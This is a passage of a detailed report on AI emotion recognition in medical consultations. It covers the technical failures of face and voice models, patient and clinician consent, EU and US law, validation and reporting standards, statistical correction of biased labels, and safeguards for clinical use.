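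*Facial expressions and emotional experience during social interaction in autism and schizophrenia* points out that both conditions can reduce expression. A doctor therefore can't tell from a "flat" label which condition is present. The paper adds that mistaking autism for schizophrenia can expose a person to antipsychotic drugs unnecessarily.

### Speech, breathlessness and the Taipei voice model

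Illness also changes the measurements that voice software uses. *Rationale and Challenges for a New Instrument for Remote Measurement* reports that, in some studies, people with more severe negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as blunted affect, vary their pitch and volume less. Parkinson's disease or a stroke can slur speech, which may also cause transcription errors. A patient with lung disease may stop mid-sentence to breathe, and software that treats long pauses as a sign of sadness or hesitation would misclassify those pauses. This risk follows from how the software works, but its size would have to be measured in breathless patients.

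When a mask covers the face, a system might recognise emotion from the voice instead. Huang, Huang and colleagues gave this as a reason for building a voice model in Taipei in *Speech Emotion Recognition Applied to Real-World Medical Consultation*. They trained it on Mandarin conversations between 44 people with acting experience, aged 19 to 30, and tested it on 869 speech segments from 11 real dermatology consultations. The model rated activation (calm to excited) and valence (negative to positive) on three levels each.

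| Accuracy | Acted conversations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 59% | 24% |
| Valence | 58% | 58% |

A random guess among three levels would be right 33% of the time, so the model did worse than chance on activation in the clinic. It tended to rate excited speech as calmer than it was, which could hide a patient's agitation.

The valence result looks better than it is, because the model mostly chose "neutral" in the consultations. Even on the acted conversations, its average recall across the three levels was 30%, slightly below chance. The study shows that a model trained on young actors can fail in a real clinic, even in the same language. The researchers didn't compare speech with and without masks, so the study can't show how much a mask affects the voice.

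### Masks, camera angles and other people in the room

A surgical mask hides the mouth and usually most of the nose. The brows remain visible, but a lowered brow is harder to interpret without the mouth. Masks also distort scores that add up movements. The pain index used in much facial software would lose its nose and upper lip component, reducing its maximum from 16 to 11. The patient who scored 10 in the earlier example would score 8 for the same pain if a mask hid her raised lip.

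Jiang and colleagues found that their model did as well on partly covered faces (64.0%) as on uncovered ones (63.3%). This is weak evidence about masks, because only about 170 of the images showed covered faces, and a hand or a lock of hair hides much less than a mask does.

Side views are a bigger problem than the front views used in most tests. When Asgarian and colleagues tested four landmark programs on faces in profile, the success rates were 35–45% for healthy older adults and 22–37% for people with dementia. These rates aren't strictly comparable with those for front views, because the researchers scored fewer landmarks, but they are low for both groups. In a consultation, patients turn towards the doctor, a relative or the computer screen, so a fixed camera will often film them from the side.

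Looking down causes similar problems. Lowered eyelids can resemble closed eyes, and the software may stop detecting the face when a patient reads a leaflet. Because people with depression look down more, software that discards those frames could have the least data on some of the patients it is meant to find. *Characteristic Facial Expressions During Visual Fixation in Japanese Older Adults*, a 2026 study, also lists distance to the camera and dental problems among the factors it did not control.

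A relative in the room adds another face and voice. If a patient's wife starts to cry and the software confuses her with the patient, it may label the patient "distressed". Averaging the labels over everyone in the room would avoid that mistake, but the result would no longer describe the patient.

When a patient speaks through an interpreter, the translated words follow the patient's face and voice by several seconds. Software that matches the face to words spoken at the same moment may pair the patient's reaction to one question with the translated answer to another. The interpreter may also translate a frightened answer in a calm voice. A voice model would then label the interpreter's tone, and a transcript in the doctor's language would contain the interpreter's choice of words.

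## Consent, privacy and the law on emotion recognition in health care

Patients who agree to be filmed know roughly what the camera will capture, but they may not expect software to label them frightened when they said they were fine. The label adds something the patient never said, and it may be wrong. Consent to filming therefore doesn't settle whether a hospital or research team may produce such labels.

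### What patients agree to

The University of Pennsylvania's *For Participants* tells people considering the Observer project that their data "will be used later in different research studies". Broad wording like this lets researchers ask questions nobody had thought of at the time of filming, but patients can't tell from it that a later study may infer feelings they kept to themselves.

Emotion recognition software can label every minute of every visit, and a hospital can store the results under the patient's name. This weakens one argument for treating consent to filming as enough, which is that people already infer patients' emotions. Doctors do so in every visit, and RIAS coders have rated distress from recordings for decades, but a coder rates a limited number of recordings for one study.

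Levy and colleagues found that patients also hide things on purpose, including that they haven't understood instructions. Software that detects this confusion would expose what they chose to hide. Some might welcome the help and others might feel humiliated, so researchers need to ask them.

A better consent form would ask separately about filming, emotion labels, sharing with other research teams, and showing the labels to a clinician or adding them to the medical record. A patient could then agree to labels for research but keep them out of the record. The form should also give an example, such as "Software may label you as distressed even if you say you are fine, and it may be wrong."

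Patients can't know before a visit what they will reveal during it. The University of British Columbia (2021) addresses this in its instructions to trainee doctors who film their own appointments. The patient signs a new form before each recording, and the trainee confirms afterwards that the patient still agrees. A second check would also suit emotion labels, especially if patients could see some of the labels before deciding. It should come before anyone trains a model on the recording, because deleting the video later doesn't remove what the model has learned from it.

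Relatives in the room need a choice as well, since the camera records their faces and voices. The Observer team let patients' families opt in, according to Penn Engineering. Consent is hardest for people with advanced dementia, who may benefit most from pain detection but often can't understand what they are agreeing to. Someone else then has to decide for them, but a patient who turns away from the camera shouldn't be ignored, even if a relative has consented.

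### Clinicians' consent

Clinicians face a different risk, because emotion labels can be used to rate their work. A doctor who agrees to be filmed for research may not want a manager to see that software rated her empathy in the lowest tenth. Refusing to be filmed is also harder for an employee, particularly a trainee whose supervisor is running the project.

The available consent figures are mostly for filming. Most patients the Observer and Mayo Clinic teams approached agreed to be filmed, as did nearly all the Mayo clinicians, but far fewer might agree to let software infer their feelings. The people who refused filming may also be the ones who would object most to emotion recognition.

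Clinicians' interest in personal dashboards of signals such as warmth is some evidence that they accept private feedback, but not that they would accept the same scores in an appraisal. A research team can reduce the pressure on clinicians to consent by having someone other than their manager ask them, and by promising in writing that their employer will never receive individual scores.

### Hiding a face while keeping its expression

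Observer's anonymisation software, MedVidDeID, extracts a transcript and removes identifying text, then removes identifying details from the audio and alters the voices. It also blurs faces and other visual identifiers. A person makes the final check.

In tests, the software de-identified more than 90% of video frames without human help and cut total review time by over 60%, according to Penn Engineering. A person would still have to fix the remaining frames, because a single clear frame can be enough to recognise someone. A 20-minute visit filmed at 25 frames per second has 30,000 frames, so a 10% failure rate would leave 3,000 frames to fix, or two minutes of video.

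Blurring a face removes the brow and mouth movements that emotion software measures. Altering a voice can change the pitch that speech software uses. The University of Pennsylvania wants researchers to analyse micro-expressions, and it also lists as an open question how to de-identify recordings while keeping them useful.

Researchers could measure expressions before blurring the faces, then share only the measurements. Observer already supplies some data in this form, including speaking time, pauses and gaze (Kertai, 2026, *Capturing Real-Time Patient-Clinician Interactions*). But other teams couldn't check the measurements against the original faces, so if the software mistook a blink for closed eyes, the error would stay in the data. Detailed measurements of how someone moves and speaks might also help to identify that person.

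Alternatively, approved researchers could analyse the original recordings on a secure computer from which they can't copy them. This preserves the facial expressions that other researchers need to check the labels, so it is probably the better choice for emotion research. But it also lets them see who the patients are, and therefore requires clear consent and close control of access.

### What the EU AI Act counts as emotion recognition

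The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, defines an emotion recognition system as AI for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's body or behaviour, such as facial expressions, gestures or tone of voice. A system can meet the definition without working out who the person is. Truly anonymous recordings may fall outside it because they no longer contain personal data, but a team that analyses faces before blurring them can't rely on this.

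The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret "emotion" broadly, so calling anger an "angry attitude" doesn't avoid the rules. The guidelines also treat software that infers students' interest and attention as emotion recognition, so labelling a patient "confused" based on their face would probably count too.

Recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes from the definition physical states such as pain and fatigue, and the mere detection of obvious expressions unless someone uses them to infer an emotion. Software that reports a smile is therefore outside the definition unless it also concludes from the smile that the patient is happy. This closely follows the distinction between a shown expression and an emotion.

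Pain software can fall inside or outside the legal definition of emotion recognition. A program that only adds up facial movements to estimate pain should be outside it. The program that Tarkhan and colleagues tested in Iran is a harder case, because it adjusts its pain score according to whether the face looks "happy" or "angry". A company selling it in Europe couldn't safely assume that the exclusion for pain applied. The same is true of software that uses a general "distress" label covering both pain and fear.

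### Which European rules apply now

The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The ban on inferring emotions at work and the duty to inform people are already in force, but the duties for high-risk systems are not.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
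| Duties for high-risk uses on the Act's own list (Annex III), including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI covered by EU product laws (Annex I), including the law on medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk duties apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged system from 2027 without ever meeting the duties, even if a newer system with the same error rate had to meet them.

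Some software will be both a medical device and an emotion recognition system. Under the amended law, its maker must follow the assessment procedure for medical devices. The rules for the two categories take effect on different dates, so a cautious maker would prepare for the earlier one.

Research may be exempt from the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list research and development among the Act's exclusions, but the exclusion for scientific research covers systems developed and put into service solely for that purpose. A university that builds its own model for one study has a good case for exemption. Its case is weaker if it runs a commercial program or a general chatbot on its recordings, and weaker still if it also uses the labels in patients' care.

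### Labelling a patient's distress

The workplace ban doesn't prevent a hospital in France from using software to detect distress from patients' faces and voices, because the patients aren't at work. The Commission's guidelines specifically place medical practitioners who use emotion recognition during an examination outside the ban.

The system would still be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give as reasons that such systems have limited reliability, lack specificity and may not work equally well in other settings. These reasons match much of the evidence from clinics. From December 2027, the duties for new systems will include oversight by people with the training and authority to overrule the software.

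The 2026 amendments also make it easier to check for bias. Testing whether software misses distress more often in one ethnic group requires data on patients' ethnicity, which European privacy law gives special protection. The amended Act gives hospitals and other users a legal basis for processing such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases, when strictly necessary and with safeguards.

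A hospital has to tell patients that it is using emotion recognition. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this applies whether the software runs during the visit or analyses a recording later. A hospital that uses new emotion software on old recordings can't assume that the original notice about filming was enough, and may have to contact patients who left years ago.

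The notice can be text, speech or an icon, as long as it is clear and accessible, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

The duty to inform gives patients limited protection. The notice doesn't have to explain the system's purpose, so a patient could learn that the software is running without learning that its labels go into the medical record. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* points out that the notice doesn't make the use lawful by itself. The hospital must also comply with data protection law, which has its own rules on what to tell patients and when an organisation may process health data.

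### Labelling a doctor's empathy

If the same hospital scored its doctors' empathy from their faces and voices, it would probably break the workplace ban. The recital doesn't list empathy among the emotions, but its list only gives examples. Under the Commission's guidelines, inferring from an employee's gestures or frown that they are unhappy or angry towards customers counts as emotion recognition. Inferring that a doctor is cold towards patients is very similar. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

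The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace has an exception for medical and safety reasons, but a hospital can't rely on that exception just because its employees provide medical care. The European Commission limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and requires any use to be strictly necessary. The exception could cover software that helps an employee with autism understand colleagues' emotions, but it would not cover software that looks for burnout or depression among staff, even if the employer meant well.

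Private training is more promising, because the guidelines allow a call centre to use emotion recognition to train employees if the results aren't shared with human resources staff and can't affect appraisals, promotion or any other part of the employment relationship. By the same reasoning, a doctor could receive private feedback on how warm she sounds. The hospital would break these conditions if it later used the scores to decide whose contract to renew.

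The ban also covers educational institutions, so it applies to medical students too. The Commission permits emotion recognition in role-play if the results can't influence a student's assessment or certification. A medical school could therefore probably use it for practice with simulated patients, but not for marking a communication exam.

A camera aimed at patients will often record staff too. Under the guidelines, a system may sometimes infer employees' emotions by accident, provided that employees aren't its main target. The hospital must try to avoid such inferences and make sure that they don't harm staff. In a consultation room, the simplest safeguard is to analyse only the patient's face and voice and discard any labels the software mistakenly gives the doctor.

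### Labelling only the transcript

The AI Act treats transcripts differently because written text isn't biometric data. Software that labels the sentence "I can't cope any more" as distress from the words alone isn't an emotion recognition system under the Act, so the workplace ban, the high-risk category for emotion recognition and the duty to inform people about it don't apply. They could all apply if the software also used tone of voice or pauses. A hospital that buys a "transcript" tool should check whether the tool discards the sound before it assigns a label.

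Treating emotion labels differently depending on whether they come from a face or from words is hard to justify from the point of view of the person being labelled. With either source, a wrong "distressed" label in the medical record can do the same harm, and a low empathy score can damage a doctor's career.

The AI Act has a separate high-risk category for software that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers, which could include software that scores doctors from transcripts. Data protection law covers transcripts that someone can link to a patient or doctor. Hospitals should ask for consent to emotion labels in both cases, because patients care about the inference and what happens to it.

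### Rules in the United States

The main American health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its privacy rule allows two ways to de-identify data. A hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including full-face photographs, comparable images and voiceprints, or a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Researchers can also use identifiable recordings if patients authorise it, and a review board can sometimes waive the need for authorisation. Penn Engineering therefore oversimplifies the law when it describes HIPAA as requiring researchers to strip out identifying details.

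HIPAA mainly controls who may use and share health information. It doesn't specifically restrict which emotions a hospital may infer from recordings it lawfully holds, and it allows hospitals to use patients' information for treatment and quality assessment without separate authorisation. An American hospital could therefore comply with HIPAA and still label patients' emotions in ways they never expected, though state laws on recording might impose further conditions.

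Whether emotion software is a medical device depends largely on its intended use. Software that helps a doctor practise sounding warmer probably isn't one, but software that identifies depression or guides pain treatment probably is. PainChek, for example, went through FDA review for its narrow use in nursing homes. Federal law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, but only if the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation, which would be difficult with a model that outputs only "depressed". The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images or certain signals, and a company would need to ask the FDA how this applies to film of a consultation.

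Illinois has gone further for therapy with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which became law in August 2025 and prohibits licensed therapists from allowing AI to detect clients' emotions or mental states. The ban isn't limited to biometric data, as the European definition is, so it appears to cover transcripts as well as faces and voices. An Illinois psychologist who used software during therapy to find mismatches between clients' words and expressions would probably break the law. The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so it doesn't settle whether a family doctor may use such software in an ordinary consultation.

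### Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion labels

Suppliers can also restrict emotion recognition. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its Azure Face service would no longer offer features that infer emotional states. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had until June 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, the difficulty of inferring feelings from faces, and privacy concerns.

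The decision removed one widely available tool, but it has less practical effect today because general vision-language models can label the emotion in a photograph when prompted, with no dedicated feature for a company to withdraw. Relying on a supplier is still risky for long studies. If the company removes or changes its model halfway through, researchers may be unable to tell whether patients' emotions changed or only the software did. A team can avoid this by using an openly available model and keeping a copy of the exact version.

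## Tests and limits to set before the labels are used

A team that wants to use emotion labels has to show that its recordings are good enough, that the labels are right for its patients, and that using them does some good. *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)* (Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues, 2020) sets out a similar sequence for digital health measures, which software calculates from sensors such as heart monitors. The paper is mainly for trials of new treatments but is meant to guide other users too. The table applies its stages to software that labels patients "distressed".

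| Stage | Question | Test for a "distressed" label |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the equipment record accurately? | Check the cameras and microphones against known images and sounds |
| Analytical validation | Does the output match a suitable reference standard? | Compare the labels with trained coders' ratings |
| Clinical validation | Does the output reflect a state that matters, in these patients and this setting? | Compare the labels with patients' own accounts in ordinary visits |
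| Clinical utility | Does using it help? | Compare care with and without the labels |

Goldsack and colleagues want teams to set pass marks before testing. They warn that manufacturers may test their products only on a small group of healthy people in a laboratory. A step counter that works for college athletes, for example, may miscount the steps of someone with nerve damage.

Before testing, a team has to state whether the label describes shown, perceived or felt emotion, and choose a reference standard that matches. A company that tests its software against human coders' ratings and then advertises that it detects feelings is making a claim it has not tested.

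The test recordings should come from clinics and clinicians not in the training data, because software can learn the look of a room or one doctor's habits. The first 100 Observer visits came from four clinics, so a team could train a model on three and test it on the fourth. A good result would be encouraging, but a test at one new clinic is only weak evidence of how the model would perform at others.

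Results for each group of patients need confidence intervals. If software finds 16 of 20 distressed patients in a group, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If it finds 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

Software should also be able to abstain, as GPT-5 did when it left 63% of the questionnaire items blank. Suppose 85% of a program's labels are right for both younger and older patients, but it labels 90% of the younger patients and only 50% of the older ones. Half the older patients get no result, and staff may take a missing label to mean that nothing is wrong. For each group, a team should therefore report how often the software abstains as well as how often its labels are right.

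### What a published test should report

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) lists the minimum that such studies should report. More than 240 people took part in agreeing on the list. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers who annotated the data and with what experience, which software version the researchers used, whether they chose the cut-off in advance, how they handled indeterminate results, and whether the people supplying the reference standard could see the software's output.

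The checklist makes gaps easier to spot but has no pass mark. A team must give details of bias checks only "if undertaken", so it can comply without doing any. In one completed copy, for a study of sound recordings, the entries for bias checks and planned sample size are blank.

Testing whether the labels improve care requires a trial. Researchers could randomly assign clinics to use the labels or not, then ask patients whether their doctor dealt with their worries. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes two guidelines for such trials, SPIRIT-AI for the plan and CONSORT-AI for the results. Both cover the algorithm's version, how people interact with the software, and the analysis of errors.

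Many studies don't measure benefits to patients. *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support* tested a system that adjusts its explanations to its user's emotions. Users rated its clarity at 8.09 on average, compared with 6.39 for a version without this feature, and also trusted it more. But they could prefer it even if it didn't benefit patients. In 2021, *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* noted that no study had yet reported the app's effect on clinical outcomes, although a major trial was under way in Australia. Records analysed by Hoti and colleagues show that nursing homes had been using PainChek since at least February 2018.

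### The Kokoro Sensor, tested on healthy people

The Kokoro Sensor, sold by CAC, labels each frame of a video positive, neutral or negative. Yoshihara, Amano and Takahashi (*Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, 2026) wanted to know whether it could help clinicians assess patients, and tested it on 40 healthy Japanese adults aged 18 to 30. They excluded anyone with a psychiatric disorder, insomnia, a stress-related condition or a disorder of the facial muscles, which left out many of the people a clinic would most want to assess.

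Participants posed a positive, a neutral and a negative expression for 30 seconds each and repeated all three half an hour later. The label the software gave most often during each 30-second pose counted as its label for that pose.

| Distinction | Agreement with the instructed expression (kappa) | Agreement between the two sessions (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| All three expressions | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Positive from neutral | 0.83 | 0.85 |
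| Negative from neutral | 0.15 | 0.36 |

The software recognised posed happiness well, but its kappa for negative expressions was 0.15, which corresponds to roughly 46 correct labels in 80 recordings, compared with 40 from guessing.

People's ratings of the software were much more favorable. Participants accepted its result for 85% of the negative expressions, and the researcher for 70%. Both could already see the software's answer when they judged it, and the rating scale had no neutral option. The researcher also knew which expression each participant was supposed to make. Yoshihara and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated agreement. A better design would collect people's ratings of the face before showing them the software's output.

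The poor result may be partly due to the posing, since a sad face is tiring to hold for 30 seconds and may relax towards neutral. But the software could do even worse in a clinic, and tests on posed faces, including this one, can't show whether it detects felt emotion.

Yoshihara and colleagues advise clinicians to use the Kokoro Sensor only as an assistive tool and to look for other evidence when its output is negative, ambiguous or at odds with the clinical picture. Recommending even assistive use is too generous for negative emotion, because the sensor barely separates negative from neutral and so gives clinicians almost no useful information. A plausible "neutral" for a distressed patient is more dangerous than a negative or ambiguous output, because it gives nobody a reason to look further.

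### How label errors create false findings

In research, errors that differ between groups can produce a false conclusion about thousands of patients. Suppose doctors show equal empathy to Black and White patients, but the software misses more of it in visits with Black patients. A study using that software could wrongly conclude that doctors show less empathy to Black patients.

| | White patients | Black patients |
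|---|---|---|
| Visits | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Visits in which the doctor shows empathy | 300 | 300 |
| Of these, labelled "empathic" | 240 (80%) | 180 (60%) |
| Other visits wrongly labelled "empathic" | 70 (10%) | 70 (10%) |
| All visits labelled "empathic" | 310 (31%) | 250 (25%) |

The team would find a gap of six percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.003, although no gap exists. The software labels about 84% of the visits correctly, which many researchers would consider good enough. Adding more visits would make the false finding look more certain. If the errors were reversed, the software could hide real discrimination.

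High label accuracy offers little protection against biased estimates. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of a drug's side effects in which the true effect was 1.0. Labels from an annotator with 85% accuracy and random errors led to an estimate of 0.62. Labels from two annotators with about 94% accuracy, whose errors fell mostly on one treatment group, led to estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. In a simulation from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

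The same problem occurs with real data. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues used 18 language models to repeat 37 annotation tasks from social science. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. Newer models may do better, but the errors were most common where the evidence for an effect was borderline, as it could easily be for a small difference in empathy between groups.

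### Correcting estimates with a hand-coded sample

Researchers can correct a biased estimate by having people code a random sample of the same visits. Counting "empathic" as 1 and anything else as 0, the calculation is:

corrected share = software's share in all visits + average of (coder's label − software's label) in the hand-coded visits

Suppose coders check 200 visits by White patients and 200 by Black patients, and the sample mirrors the full set exactly. They find empathy in 60 visits in each group, but the software labels 62 of the White patients' visits and 50 of the Black patients' "empathic".

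| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Software's share in all visits | 31% | 25% |
| Correction from the group's own sample | −1 point | +5 points |
| Share after separate corrections | 30% | 30% |
| Share after one pooled correction of +2 points | 33% | 27% |

Correcting each group separately removes the false gap, but a pooled correction leaves all six points in place because it moves both groups by the same amount. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) proves that hand-coding more visits can't remove this bias while the correction stays pooled. The correction method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI), though Mozer shows that survey statisticians have used the same formula for averages since the 1970s.

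The correction works only if researchers choose the hand-coded visits at random, or at least know each visit's chance of selection. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, warn that reusing visits that helped train the model makes the results look more precise than they are. The coders' labels must also be right, because the method reproduces any bias the coders share.

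It may also save less work than researchers hope. In the example, the margin of error on the corrected gap is about ±7 percentage points, compared with ±8 if the team used only the 400 hand-coded visits. Better software would save more. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of hand-coded labels a study needs, so a team can work out beforehand whether the software is worth using. Baumann and colleagues found that statistical corrections reduced false positives but could make researchers miss many more real effects. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%.

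### Keeping disagreement and recording the set-up

When annotators disagree about whether a doctor was empathic, a dataset should keep each person's label and relevant details about that person, such as age. A majority vote would erase a consistent difference between, say, older and younger annotators.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) estimated how offensive different age groups found online comments. Confidence intervals based only on GPT-5.2's labels contained a group's true average 12% to 53% of the time, depending on the prompt. Adding human labels raised this to 95%. The researchers then collected more human labels from the groups the model represented worst. For people aged 50 and over, this cut the average error from 5.64 to 5.24 percentage points, but the average error across all age groups rose from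 3.86 to 6.04. A research team with a fixed budget may therefore have to choose between reducing error for one group and reducing the average error across groups.

The dataset should also include the model's probabilities, since *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping only the top label can make later corrections less efficient. A team should record the model version, prompt and settings, because, as Mozer points out, companies often update language models without notice. If coders check labels from one version and the rest come from another, a correction based on the checked labels may not apply to the rest.

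Choosing the model and prompt before seeing any results also guards against picking a combination because it gives a significant result. Picking among their models and a handful of reworded prompts let Baumann and colleagues produce a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses in which no effect existed. A published study should report every combination of model and prompt the team tried.

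### Safeguards during care

Even software that passes every test will mislabel some patients, so a clinic has to limit the harm a wrong label can do.

One option is to describe behaviour instead of naming an emotion. A doctor can check the statement "The patient has spoken for 40 seconds in the past ten minutes" against the recording, but can't check "withdrawn" in the same way. *Battling Bias in Primary Care Encounters* describes Entendre, a system designed to give clinicians live feedback on cues such as talk time, turn-taking and nodding. *Designing Communication Feedback Systems To Reduce Healthcare Providers’ Implicit Biases* also covers tools that give feedback after the visit, which seem better suited to training because they don't distract the doctor from the patient. The warmth scores in *ConverSense* are harder to check, and its laboratory study involved only five physicians, with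 actors playing the patients. Describing behaviour leaves the interpretation to the doctor, who can still get it wrong, for instance by mistaking the effects of a sore throat for sadness.

Alternatively, the software can prompt the doctor to ask how the patient is coping. The patient then supplies the answer, so a false alarm does little harm. But doctors may stop asking patients when no prompt appears. A clinic can check for this by comparing how often doctors ask such patients before and after it introduces the software.

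Keeping labels out of the medical record stops a wrong label from reaching the patient's other clinicians. The doctor can instead write down what the patient said. The people who check the software for errors still need the labels, so the clinic should keep them in a separate log that only those people can open, and delete them on a fixed date.

Patients should be able to see and contest their labels. If the software labels a patient as angry and she says she isn't, staff have no better evidence to overrule her. Letting patients contest labels is a weak safeguard on its own because it gives ill people another task, and because patients who pretend to understand their doctor are unlikely to dispute a label of "understood".

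Goldsack and colleagues advise repeating analytical validation whenever the algorithm changes, which a team can do with existing recordings. A clinic could keep a few hundred hand-coded clips, run each new version on them before staff use it, and compare the errors for each group of patients. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the clinic should also repeat the test on a schedule, in case the supplier changes something without announcing it.

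A clinic that can't do all of this should at least use prompts and keep the labels out of the record, because both steps limit the damage from unnoticed errors.

### Use with oversight or no use at all

The case for supervised use is that busy clinicians miss things, and prompting them to ask a question can do little harm. In PainChek, a narrow example of supervised use, a trained person scores most of the signs.

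*Cancer Patients' Perception, Acceptance, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Emotional Distress Assessment* describes a test of software that analysed patients' faces while they waited in an oncology clinic. Of those who took part, 88% found the analysis meaningful and 98% did not find it stressful. They had all accepted an invitation to try it, so people who dislike being analysed may have declined. Their answers also don't show whether the labels were right.

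The case against any use in care starts from a weakness in oversight. A supervisor has to be able to tell when the software is wrong, and the best way to check a felt emotion is to ask the patient. Once the doctor has asked, the label has served only as a reminder to ask. A clinic could instead ask every patient a short question about distress, without using a camera. That would avoid errors that fall most heavily on people whose faces or voices the software reads badly, and patients wouldn't have to wonder what a machine was inferring about them.

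Some patients say they are fine when they aren't, and the software might identify a few of them. A trial could test this by asking every patient a routine question about how they feel and also using the software for some of them. If the trial instead compared the software with ordinary care, in which doctors may not ask at all, the software would look more useful than it is.

There is still a reasonable case for using supervised software with patients who can't answer questions, such as those with advanced dementia. If patients can speak, clinics should ask them how they feel and leave emotion labels out of their care unless a trial shows that the software adds information beyond their answers.
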